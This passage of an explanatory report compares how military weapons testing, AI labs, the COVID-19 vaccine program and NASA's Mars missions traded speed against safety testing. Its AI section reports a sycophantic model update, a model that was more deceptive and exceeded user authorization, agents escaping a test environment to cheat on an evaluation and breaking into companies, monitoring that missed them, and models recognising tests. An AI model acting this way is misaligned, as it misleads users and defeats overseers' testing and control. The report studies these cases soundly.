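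The action officers then had no access to IDA's data for about two months, while they were covering for colleagues who had left. Without the government's own test results, the office could hardly check anyone's claims about them. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data store. IDA had funded its expertise through contracts with the office, so one memo put both the office and the analysts it relied on at risk.

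Oversight was already thin for weapons on the fast track. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a route for prototypes and quick fielding that skips many of the usual steps, and the law does not explicitly place these programs under the office. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but in February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110. GAO reported that action officers worried the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but it did not say that any service had done so.

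Congress has resisted the cuts. Capaccio reports in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that its 2026 spending agreement provided $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including the office, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. Lawmakers also wanted a report on the effects of the cuts within two months of the agreement becoming law, but had not received it by May 2026.

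### The case for a smaller office

The argument for speed is that people can also die because a weapon arrives late. In November 2025, according to Military Times, Hegseth said the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He would accept more weapons that disappoint if troops got useful ones sooner. Regulators make a similar trade when they approve a drug for a fatal disease on limited evidence. Independent testers see the failures of weapons fielded too early, but nobody reports annually on soldiers who lacked a weapon because it was still in testing.

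A separate complaint is that DOT&E duplicates the work of the services' own test organizations. Its job had also grown well beyond what the law required. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under Biden, said that scaling it back "might make some sense", though he valued its work.

Jones, who works at the Energetics Technology Center, makes the most detailed case. He writes that some program managers see the office as a "black box" that responds slowly and then asks for new tests late in development. Some of those tests revealed important problems, while others caused a lot of rework. He would prefer testers to assess data continuously as a weapon develops, without having to approve each plan in advance. But he does not think the office failed at its legal duty, and he calls it an open question whether such drastic cuts were the best way to reform it.

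The evidence that the office causes much delay is the weak point in this case. A 2015 GAO study, which Jones himself cites, found that the office and program managers had significant disagreements in fewer than 10% of the programs it reviewed from 2010 to 2014, and usually settled them with modest delay and expense. In the few serious disputes, GAO thought the office's concerns were valid. One was about whether to test the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford against the shock of nearby explosions, and Congress eventually required the test.

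Delays seem to start long before final testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) put the average expected time to deliver a first usable version at about 12 years across 79 major programs. In 2019, shortly before the Pentagon rewrote its buying rules to emphasize speed, the average for 82 programs was about 10 years. The two groups were not identical, but there is no sign that the new rules made major programs faster. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it often reveals that a program began with unrealistic plans. Removing the tester would hide such a problem for longer without making the plan more realistic.

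### Bringing testers in earlier

GAO's 2025 report describes a way to save time without giving up tests. Traditionally, the services run the main operational test on weapons from the first small production batch. Production has already begun by then, so fixing a design fault means changing the production line and perhaps rebuilding finished weapons. If testers helped write the development plan, they could identify untestable requirements and collect useful data from the earliest prototypes. Operational testers could then reuse results from developmental tests and have less to do at the end.

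The other half of the proposal is to test in repeated rounds. A team builds a version with only the essential features, lets users try it, corrects what fails and builds the next version. It can also try changes on a digital twin, a detailed computer model that the team keeps matched to the real weapon. An early failure leaves time to fix the problem and test again, and projects often lack that time when validation comes last.

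Pentagon policy for software and urgent purchases already included parts of this approach, but the rules for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not carried out any of the 13, according to Warren's office.

GAO based its advice on the methods of leading companies, which it compared with the Pentagon's written policies and program documents. It did not measure how many failures early testing prevents in weapons programs, so the safety benefit is plausible but unquantified.

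Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth appointed to run the testing office, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that testers should work with program managers from the start, when faults are "significantly cheaper and easier to mitigate". He also wants to merge contractor, developmental and operational testing as far as possible. Reformers and critics of the cuts therefore agree about much of the method but disagree about whether so few people can carry it out. Early involvement probably takes more of the office's time per program, at least at first, because testers must follow each program for years before the final test.

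### Looking for harm in the field

The M16 is the clearest older example of troops receiving a weapon that nobody had tested as they would use it. In 1964 the Army changed the gunpowder in the rifle's ammunition. The new powder made the rifle fire faster and left more residue, and the Army had not given the chamber a chrome lining to resist fouling and corrosion. When Colt, the manufacturer, had trouble passing acceptance tests with the new powder, the Army let the company test with the old powder, even though soldiers in Vietnam were firing the new one.

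M16 rifles jammed in combat in Vietnam, and some soldiers died beside their jammed rifles. In 1967 a House subcommittee led by Richard Ichord concluded that a new ammunition powder was a major cause of the failures and that test data had not justified the change. The Army then lined the chambers with chrome, modified the mechanism and issued more cleaning kits, and the rifle became much more reliable. Pressure to field the rifle was only part of the cause, since the Army changed the powder mainly to meet its own ammunition specification. But the case shows that a weapon can pass its tests and still fail when the tests leave out a condition of real use.

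Nothing comparable has become public since the 2025 cuts. The action officers warned GAO of a greater risk that weapons will arrive with "undocumented operational shortfalls", but they did not identify any weapon that had. Their warning deserves weight because they do the work, though they also had reason to defend an office that had just lost most of its staff. The service test organizations still test weapons that have left the list, and some of those tests may be as good as before.

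The lack of known harm is also weak evidence that the cuts were safe. A weapon that left the list in 2025 may not reach troops for years, and many weapons see little combat after that. Soldiers discovered the M16's faults quickly because thousands of them were using it in a war. A missile defense system might not face a real attack for decades, so testing may be the only way to learn that it does not work.

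It is also hard to say how much harm the old office prevented. The Air Force began accepting its KC-46 refueling tanker in 2019 even though the camera system that crews use to guide the fuel boom was flawed and needed a substantial redesign. The testing office was at full strength then and could report the problem publicly, but it could not make the Air Force wait.

A fair study would compare weapons that left the list with similar ones that stayed on it, counting the tests each program planned and completed and its failures after fielding. The office may have dropped the programs that worried it least, which would bias the comparison. The necessary records are also becoming harder to get. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon called this a security measure, and an official cited adversaries' use of AI, according to Terrill. Readers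 now need a military access card to get the reports through the official route.

The law requires an unclassified version of the annual report. POGO thinks the removal breaks the law and has posted copies of the old reports and oversight lists. An investigator could use those copies to reconstruct how the office tested weapons before the cuts, but not to find out how weapons perform afterwards.

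## Do AI labs cut safety testing to meet launch dates?

AI labs are applied research institutes that sell the results of their own research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each build and test their own models and decide when to release them, and no regulator sets a minimum amount of testing. Unnamed staff have said that OpenAI shortened its tests to keep up with rivals, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held models back on safety grounds. Outsiders cannot tell which is more typical because no lab publishes how long it tests each model.

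### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to assess new models (summarized in Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, had gone through six months of testing, while testers had days for the newer and more capable o3 (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the shorter period "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

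Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to Windows Central, so a one-week test could easily have missed them.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. To match the old six-month total in one week, a team would have to do about 26 times as much testing per day. Software can probably manage that for tests that put thousands of fixed questions to a model and score the answers. It helps much less when an expert has to spend weeks learning how a model fails.

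Testers also complained that they often worked on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the released versions. Testing checkpoints spreads the work over a longer period, so a model may get more testing than the few days spent on its last version. But any later change makes the results a less reliable guide to the released model.

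Outsiders could check one of the complaints. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning tests, in which testers give a model extra training on, for example, biology, to see how much it could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. The company answered that nobody requires such tests and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. The newsletter Obsolete also asked about the shortened test periods, and a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's updated safety policy.

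Windows Central describes a similar report from 2024 that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests before launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch was stressful for its staff.

The two reports make it fairly likely that launch dates shortened some tests at OpenAI, but they are weaker evidence of how much safety was lost. People who talk to reporters may be the most worried members of a team, and nobody has traced a particular harm to the days cut from o3's schedule.

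### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times story, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

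OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Training makes a model more likely to give responses that score well on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked harmless alone, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

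The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems. Managers launched the update despite the testers' concerns, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

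The company's review mentions no deadline, so this case is not evidence that a launch date cut a test short. It is closer to the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because user approval was easy to measure and counted for more than a harm that nobody was measuring. Much like the Challenger engineers, the expert testers had a worry but not the data to prove it.

A test of ordinary size would also reveal little about rare harms at this scale. Even 3,000 trial conversations could miss a harm that occurs in one conversation in 1,000. If 500 million users each had one conversation a week, that harm would affect 500,000 of them every week.

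OpenAI had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch. It promised to start treating deception, unreliability and similar faults as reasons to stop a release, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or an expert's judgment.

### Late reports and rules that mention rivals

When a lab releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card or model card, a report that describes the safety tests and their results. Some of these reports have come weeks after launch. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, 2025, and published the system card on February 25. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model was not at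 the frontier.

A company may finish safety testing before launch and write up the results afterwards, so a late report does not show that the tests were late. But outsiders then see the evidence only after the release, when their objections can no longer delay it.

The large labs also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will require as their models become more dangerous. Some now take competitors' actions into account. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce any adjustment, and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

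Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral promise, made in its first framework in 2023, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the framework separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

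These clauses are better documented than the complaints about test periods because the companies wrote them. They show that both companies expected rivalry to limit how cautious they could be, but they are not evidence that either company dropped a particular test because of a rival.

### Models that the labs held back

According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two smaller models later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

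*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether the model stayed within the limits of what the user had authorized and one of how it reported its actions. The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Persistence is useful in a product but becomes a fault when the model exceeds its instructions without checking back, as Jain described in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

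This is the clearest public case of an AI lab giving up a launch date because of a test result. It also suggests that OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to block releases over faults that included deception. The sacrifice was limited, though, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and OpenAI released a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Outsiders cannot know how many models OpenAI or its rivals released after similar doubts.

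Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage, pretraining, the long and expensive run in which a model learns from an enormous body of text before further training shapes its behavior. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

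At the same time, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has already delayed some launches. It is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models.

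Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a six-week wait to slow progress very little. The table gives the estimates its researcher Eli Lifland published the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Amodei proposes the longer wait in the last row for the whole industry.

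| Step | Estimated effect (median) |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

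The first estimate is that a 42-day wait causes an overall delay of two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of the wait. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run waits. The 14-day wait has more effect because the company would repeat it with each new model, and each model helps to build the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not an independent check. Lifland says the estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain.

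These figures measure how much the steps slow the arrival of dangerous AI, but a delay can also add to a safety margin by giving people time to work on security and alignment. If 100 of the reassigned staff did that for the six weeks, they would put in 600 weeks of work, or more than 11 years of one person's time. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the problems are. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small.

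Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the delay puts it at any disadvantage. A LessWrong commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic could answer by publishing its earlier schedule. Another commenter pointed out that a public promise to pause would be embarrassing to fake, because an employee could expose it.

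Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had gone public on November 19, raising a record $81 billion, as reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The rise fits Robert Gourdie's view that investors can support careful work, but it is weak evidence because rumors of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the same weekend.

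In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei accepts that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real". He argues that a leading company can counteract it, because recruits and customers reward good practices and rivals then copy them. He has an obvious interest in this argument, but he still wants Congress to slow every lab. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs in September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Both men seem to think that a lab can slow down much further if its competitors do too, as Hill and Stein's work on protein research would also suggest.

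### Harm before the launch

Testing before launch protects the public only if the model can do little damage before then. This was a reasonable assumption when models could only answer questions. Labs now run unreleased models as agents that write code, use tools and carry out research, and some of these agents have caused harm outside the lab.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *We can't trust them completely*. Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during Anthropic's own tests. Both labs acknowledged running the models without the safeguards they use on public versions. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled", and its technical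 report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions.

A lab can have a good reason to switch off safeguards in a test, since it needs to know what a model could do if someone got around them. But it then has to contain the model by other means, and the number of days spent testing doesn't measure how well it does so. In these incidents the tests themselves created the danger, so a longer test period would have added risk unless the lab had also improved containment.

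Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought that missing safeguards and too little red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, may have contributed to some of the incidents, but he did not say which. No one has shown that launch dates were to blame.

OpenAI responded in August by pausing frontier training and shifting resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its safety framework and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. That is one of the few public figures for what a safety measure costs an AI lab. On August 18, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an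 era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the level of hacking ability its framework calls critical. It launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. In late September, it disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

The labs have started to run some of their checks earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Anthropic's 14-day wait also applies before launch, but only to research aimed at improving later models, not to every internal use of a new model.

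### When a model recognizes the test

Tests are also losing value because models increasingly mention in their reasoning that they might be being tested, a problem that has little to do with schedules. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic has said that such suspicion makes a model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

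The rule of three gives a rough idea of what this could cost. Suppose that testers run n trials and see no harm, and that in a share q of them the model recognizes the test and behaves well for that reason. Only the remaining trials show how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm in those situations becomes

3 / ((1 − q) · n)

If q is 0.96, only 120 of 3,000 trials count, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. The team would need 75,000 trials to get back to 0.1%, so a full day of testing would yield about as much evidence as one hour did before.

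This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that recognition always improves behavior. The institute's figure shows how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often that changed what it did. But a lab that kept its test period the same length while recognition became more common could still lose part of its safety margin.

### Outside testers and dismissed researchers

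Outside testers can correct for a lab's incentives only if the lab gives them access to a model in time. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release. It has since reversed that request, according to a Telegraph story summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal rests on that one newspaper's report, because representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Any testing time the institute lost because of the request was lost for political reasons, not to meet a launch date.

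The same administration has also slowed a launch. In June 2026, because of security concerns, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as an employee. They could see far more than a tester who receives a finished model for a few days. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require every frontier AI company to admit such evaluators.

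The position of a lab's own safety staff also matters, as a dispute at OpenAI illustrates. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job.

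Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs rules about confidential information, and an employee could break them while raising a valid concern. The three researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the public will find it harder to learn about shortened tests, since most of what it knows about them came from staff.

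### What no lab publishes

Labs publish the results of many tests but very little about the effort behind them. No lab reports how many hours it spent testing each model, how many people did the work, how long outside testers had access, or which planned tests it dropped. Labs also don't regularly report when managers go ahead with a launch over testers' objections. OpenAI admitted that it had launched the GPT-4o update despite such objections, but only after the update had failed in public.

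Even employees may not know whether their lab cuts safety testing to meet launch dates. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was very siloed, and that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through.

An investigator could learn a lot from a few dates for each model: when testers first received a version they could test, when they received the final one, and when the company set and changed the launch date. The investigator could then compare launches that a company brought forward after a rival's release with its other launches. The investigator would also need the original test plan, because two models with equal test periods may have gone through very different tests. Labs almost certainly have most of these records, and embedded evaluators could collect them if their agreements allowed them to publish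 what they found.

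## Can development go faster without cutting safety work?

Two well-documented US government programs tried to speed up development, with different results. Operation Warp Speed helped companies produce two COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, with full-sized trials. The companies saved much of their time by starting steps before earlier ones had finished, and the government took on most of the financial risk. NASA's "Faster, Better, Cheaper" program flew inexpensive spacecraft through the 1990s and did well at first, but it lost two poorly tested Mars missions within three months in 1999. Managers had fixed the missions' budget, schedule and scientific goals, which left too little time and money for testing.

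### Where the vaccine program found the time

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first human trials began in March. On May 15 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defense departments that supported six vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna started phase 3 trials in July and had results in November, and the FDA authorized both vaccines for emergency use in December. According to BioCentury, no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever taken less than four years to develop.

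For GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), auditors sent each company a questionnaire and compared its work with the usual development sequence. The table combines their findings with the public record of the trials.

| Step | Usual practice | Operation Warp Speed | Cost to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Finish the main studies before testing in people | At least half the companies ran some studies during the human trials or relied on earlier vaccines of the same type | Some results came after volunteers had received the vaccine |
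| Dose | Look for the lowest dose that works | One company picked a tolerable dose with the best chance of working | No lowest effective dose at launch |
| Trial sites | Recruit sites for each trial | The NIH combined networks it already ran, mostly for HIV research | None |
| Trial phases | Review one phase before starting the next | Phase 3 began before phase 1 had ended | Less long-term data when phase 3 began |
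| Manufacturing | Begin most large-scale production after the results | Begin during the trials | None, but the doses might be useless |
| FDA review | Wait for a complete application | Read data in batches as companies finished them | None, if the FDA had enough reviewers |
| Follow-up | At least six months after the last dose, for a full license | A median of two months, for emergency authorization | At least four months postponed |

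Much of an ordinary development schedule is waiting. One company told GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time took three weeks. The companies also postponed some safety work, so only part of the time they saved came from paperwork. The first volunteers probably took more risk than usual.

COVID-19 vaccine developers still ran large trials. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna about 30,000, and half the participants in each trial received a placebo. Independent data and safety monitoring boards reviewed the accumulating results at points fixed in advance, and the FDA wanted a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, according to *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022). In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19, an effectiveness of about 95%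 (1 − 8/162).

The people with authority to stop the COVID-19 vaccine trials did so when safety concerns arose. AstraZeneca's American trial was halted for more than six weeks after a volunteer in Britain developed a neurological illness, and Johnson & Johnson paused its own for 11 days. Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* quotes Moncef Slaoui, the program's scientific head, as saying his team had worked out which parts of development "we can accelerate and those we shouldn't".

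The program also faced political pressure because President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3, 2020. Before accepting the job, Slaoui had asked officials whether anyone would interfere, the Pulitzer Center reports. That October the FDA told companies to follow volunteers for a median of two months after the last dose, which in practice ruled out authorization before the election. The White House had held back the guidance, but FDA officials published the requirement in papers for their outside advisers. The FDA kept to its minimum because its staff were willing to defy the White House, and programs can't count on regulators doing that.

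### Who paid for the speed

By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines. Commitments for individual vaccines ranged from $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca's to $2.48 billion for Moderna's. Pfizer paid for its own development and took a government order for $1.95 billion of finished doses, so it bore the risk of failure but knew it had a buyer.

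Companies normally wait for trial results because a factory run for a failed vaccine is money lost. Suppose the run costs K and the vaccine works with probability p. Starting early wastes (1 − p)K on average, and if the vaccine works, it delivers doses m months sooner. If each month is worth V to whoever is deciding, an early start pays when

p · m · V > (1 − p) · K

With even odds, a $1 billion run and four months saved, V has to exceed $250 million a month. A company counts only its own profit in V, but a government can also count lives and the reopening of the economy, which in a pandemic are worth far more than that. Public money therefore made it sensible to do work in parallel that a company would have done in sequence. Some of the government's bets failed, including AstraZeneca's vaccine, which the FDA never authorized.

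When the program fell behind, it missed its production target but did not shrink its trials. Officials had aimed for 300 million doses, with the first doses due by January 2021, and companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month. Haste did cause manufacturing problems. In early 2021, a contractor's plant in Baltimore spoiled up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine by contaminating them with material from AstraZeneca's. Quality checks caught the batch before anyone received it.

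### Harms too rare for the trials

About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its main trial. By the rule of three, a harm that none of them suffered could still affect up to one person in 7,300. The earliest US reports put anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, at 11.1 cases per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. At Pfizer's rate, there was about a 60% chance of seeing no cases in the trial's roughly 44,000 doses. Both companies' trials had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines.

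Only more volunteers, not longer follow-up, would have helped with this harm, because over 70% of the cases came within 15 minutes of the injection. The same is true of the rare clotting disorder caused by Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which occurred about 4 times per million doses. The company would have had to vaccinate about 750,000 volunteers, more than 30 times as many as it did, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It paused its trial because one vaccinated volunteer developed such a clot, but a single case could not show that the vaccine was responsible.

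Surveillance after authorization found these harms fairly quickly. US officials suspended Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in April 2021, about six weeks after authorizing it, because of six clotting cases in nearly seven million doses. By June they had also linked the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines to heart inflammation, mostly in young men. Among males aged 12 to 29, there were roughly 40 cases per million second doses.

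Postponing four months of follow-up still reduced the safety margin, because those months could have revealed a harm that took that long to appear. GAO reports that the FDA believes most adverse events after vaccination occur within six weeks. With about 3,000 Americans dying of COVID-19 each day in January 2021, the case for authorizing the vaccines first and continuing follow-up afterwards was very strong. It would be much weaker for a product whose users could safely wait.

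### Faster, better, cheaper

Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator, began the "Faster, Better, Cheaper" initiative in 1992 to fly many small missions instead of a few large ones. He moved work to private industry and minimized government oversight, according to Government Executive's *NASA urged to get serious about 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001). In a May 1992 speech, he asked staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the California institute that runs most of NASA's planetary missions, to do all this "without compromising safety". None of the spacecraft carried people, so safety meant the survival of the mission.

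NASA's "Faster, Better, Cheaper" approach worked for several years, but four out of five missions failed in 1999. Ward (2010), in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, counted nine successes in the first ten missions. Mars Pathfinder, which landed a small rover in 1997, cost a fifteenth as much as the Viking missions to Mars in the 1970s. The asteroid mission NEAR launched 27 months after NASA funded it and cost $122 million, against an estimate of $200 million.

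Two of the four were Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, which JPL and its contractor Lockheed Martin developed as one project, Mars '98. NASA appointed a panel under Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, to compare the lost missions with successful ones. The comparison with Pathfinder comes from NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000).

| Development cost, millions of 1999 dollars | Pathfinder (one lander and a rover) | Mars '98 (an orbiter and a lander) |
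|---|---|---|
| Project management | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparing operations | 10 | 6 |
| Spacecraft | 134 | 133 |
| Science instruments | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | none |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 196 | 188 |

Mars '98 had to deliver two spacecraft and about three times as much science for slightly less than Pathfinder, already a cheap mission, had cost. Young's panel concluded that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30%. Management and mission engineering, where much of the checking happens, got about half of what Pathfinder had spent on them.

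### How NASA lost two Mars missions

Mars Climate Orbiter fired small thrusters throughout its flight to keep its flywheels from spinning too fast, and each firing nudged it slightly off course. Lockheed Martin's ground software reported the size of these nudges in pound-seconds, but JPL's navigators expected newton-seconds, so they underestimated each nudge by a factor of 4.45. They had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometers above Mars on September 23, 1999, but it probably came in at 57 kilometers, below the 80 kilometers it needed to survive.

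Anyone can mix up units. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) is mostly about why nobody caught the mistake in nine months of flight:

- Nobody appears to have tested the software from end to end.
- The navigators noticed that something was wrong in April, within a week of starting to use the files, but they pursued it by email and did not file a formal report.
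- They joined shortly before launch, had taken no part in the design reviews, and did not know how the orbiter differed from an earlier one.
- One navigator and a team leader handled the orbiter, while the same operations project was running two other missions.
- The team discussed a last maneuver to raise the orbiter's path, but had never prepared for it.

The Los Angeles Times' *String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault* reports that accident investigators also found a widespread belief on the team that "orbiting Mars is routine". JPL had succeeded at Mars before, and staff seem to have treated that record as evidence that a less-tested spacecraft would succeed too, much as NASA's engineers once did with the shuttle's seals.

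Mars Polar Lander disappeared on December 3, 1999. The project had left out the equipment for sending data during descent to save money, so only a probable cause could be identified. Sensors in the legs were supposed to signal when the lander touched the ground. The jolt of the legs unfolding probably set them off early, causing the software to shut down the engines about 40 meters up. Engineers had run a test that could have revealed this, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, and they did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

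After losing the orbiter, JPL had assigned more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that might destroy the lander. They listed this fault as a possibility but were satisfied by Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its tests. This suggests that a late review, even by 50 experts, is a poor substitute for a test.

JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) says that JPL supervised the project with about ten people, and that much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, with a few working 80. Many key technical areas depended on a single person, with no colleague to notice errors. JPL's reviewers thought the project's use of computer analysis in place of some tests was generally reasonable, but several of the models had not been properly validated. The lander also carried two small probes, built to hit the ground at 200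 meters per second, and neither was heard from again. Managers had canceled the only planned impact test of a complete, powered probe, with the agreement of senior officials at JPL and NASA headquarters.

NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) traces part of the trouble to a misunderstanding between JPL and NASA Headquarters. JPL's managers thought they could not question the budget, and they presented the project favorably to keep Headquarters, their customer, happy. Headquarters, which had not ordered anyone to cut tests, took this as agreement that the budget was enough.

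### What gave way

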